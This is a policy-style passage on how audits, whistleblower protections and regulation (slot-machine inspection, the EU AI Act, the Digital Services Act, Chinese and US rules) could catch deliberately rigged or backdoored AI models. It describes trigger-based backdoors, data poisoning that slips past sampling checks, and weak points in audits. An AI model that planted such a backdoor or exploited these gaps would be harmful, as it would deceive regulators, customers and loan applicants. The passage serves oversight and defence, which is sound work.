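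An audit costing a few hundred thousand dollars is a small expense for a company that trains the largest models, but for the contractor in the loan example it could be more than the bank paid. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that small companies might drop a product if they had to pay for even the lightest audit. But if the contractor sells the same model to forty banks, one audit can serve them all, and each bank's share would be modest. Brundage and colleagues note that somebody has to pay, whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers.

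### People who know and talk

An employee who watched a colleague add 200 invented loans to the training file doesn't need a scanner to detect the tampering, and may also know why the colleague did it. Uber's Greyball came to light because employees talked to a reporter. Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006, but only to their superiors, and the cars stayed on sale for years.

The difference may have been partly luck, but the law can make it easier to speak up. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report certain breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects some employees of the largest AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger, which would not include a rigged loan model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests also paying bounties to people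 who disclose that a company has hidden computing power from its auditors.

Employees can't report tampering that they don't know about. Brundage and colleagues write that employees can raise concerns only if they are well informed about what their organisation is building. One person with access to the training data may be enough to plant a backdoor without anyone else knowing. In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems, so few people remain who could report wrongdoing.

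### How regulators check slot machines

Casino regulators have looked for rigged software for decades. In Nevada, a manufacturer must get approval for a new slot machine before it reaches a casino, and engineers at the state's laboratory or an approved private one check the program against specific state rules. The machine's theoretical payout must be at least 75% of what players bet. It must pick outcomes at random, and engineers check this with a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome appears with how often it should. The result must not depend on earlier games or on the size of the bet. Once the program has picked an outcome, it may not make a further decision that changes what the player sees.

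The laboratory also records a hash of the approved program, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the program inside a casino's machine. Manufacturers need new approval for changes, and they pay for the testing. Where private laboratories do the testing, the manufacturer can often choose which one, but the regulator decides which laboratories qualify.

Two insiders nevertheless got past checks of this kind. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer who checked slot machines for Nevada's gaming regulator, altered some of them to pay out when somebody inserted coins in a particular sequence. In AI terms, this was a backdoor with a trigger. He was caught only after an accomplice won a suspicious $100,000 at keno in New Jersey.

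Eddie Tipton ran information security for an association of American state lotteries. He added code to its random-number software that made the winning numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening. An independent laboratory had certified the software. The software would almost certainly have passed a statistical test, because its numbers were properly random on all other days. Investigators became suspicious when nobody would openly claim a $16.5 million prize, and identified Tipton from a shop's video of the person buying the ticket.

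The hash comparison would transfer easily to AI. A regulator could keep the hash of an approved loan model and compare it with the hash of the bank's copy at almost no cost, although this wouldn't catch tampering in the compiler or the settings. The rest of slot-machine inspection works because engineers can read the machine's rules in its source code and everyone agrees what a fair machine does, and neither is true of a loan model.

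### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness but not software that detects financial fraud, so the bank's loan model counts as high-risk and the model that freezes payment cards does not.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", the corruption of a ready-made component used in training. The contractor isn't an unauthorised third party in its own system, so the article doesn't cover a malicious designer.

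Other articles require the contractor to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to document where the data came from, its main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A contractor with a hidden purpose would have to falsify that documentation. Giving misleading information to the authorities can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, but the fine is a deterrent only if someone compares the documentation with the model.

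For most high-risk uses on the EU AI Act's main list, including credit scoring, nobody outside the company has to check the model before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. The main exception is systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other biometric features, which need an outside examiner, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body too.

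The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. A notified body can see the training data, and can demand the trained model if everything else has proved insufficient. National authorities have similar powers over systems already on the market and don't depend on fees from the provider.

None of these duties applies to the bank's contractor yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the deadline for credit assessment, among other uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for the main list now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated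 products from 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October they had published one of the standards, on how companies manage quality.

Rules for general-purpose models, such as the one that writes the bank's credit reports, have applied since August 2025. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires outside evaluations of the riskiest models if the developer can find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it.

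### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the only regime described here that requires a yearly audit. The requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit of whether they comply with the Act, give the auditor access to their data and premises, and later publish the report with confidential parts removed.

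The platform picks its auditor. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Gujarat had similar rules. The reform there stopped audited companies from choosing and paying their auditors, but the Act leaves both to the platform and doesn't require routine back-checks.

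The audit can catch some deliberate rigging, because Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria they use to recommend content. If a shopping site secretly promoted its owner's products, its published criteria would be false, and an auditor who tested the ranking could report a breach without proving intent. But auditors have to check compliance with the Act, not search for hidden behaviour in general, so they would probably miss a ranking rule that acts only on a rare trigger. The European Commission can also inspect a platform directly and demand an explanation of its algorithms.

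### China

China has no general AI law, but its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, ban deliberate rigging more directly than the European rules do. Providers may not use algorithms to manipulate search rankings or lists of trending topics, or to evade supervision. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

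Public chatbots of that kind must also pass a security assessment. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a firm, and the regulator can run its own tests before accepting the registration. Under the technical requirements published in 2024, which became the basis for a national standard, the provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. If an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes even one is about 1 in 1,000, and the sample could contain up to 160 bad items and still pass.

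The assessment mainly tests the model's output. Its list of unacceptable content starts with material that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail for lacking a political slant that the state requires. A pass would therefore not reassure a foreign customer worried about such a slant.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law that requires an audit of a private company's AI model. An executive order of June 2026 asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Within weeks, however, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this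 amounts to a licensing system in practice.

Under this arrangement the developer neither chooses nor pays the checker, which removes the problem that the Gujarat reform set out to solve. It doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since a government may want a model to serve its own purposes. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose the framework's details, so the public doesn't know what the testers look for. Since 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre has been explicitly instructed to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour, but that instruction concerns the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

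For chatbots that the federal government buys, a July 2025 order prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications or its own test results, so federal buyers, too, may end up relying on the developer's word.
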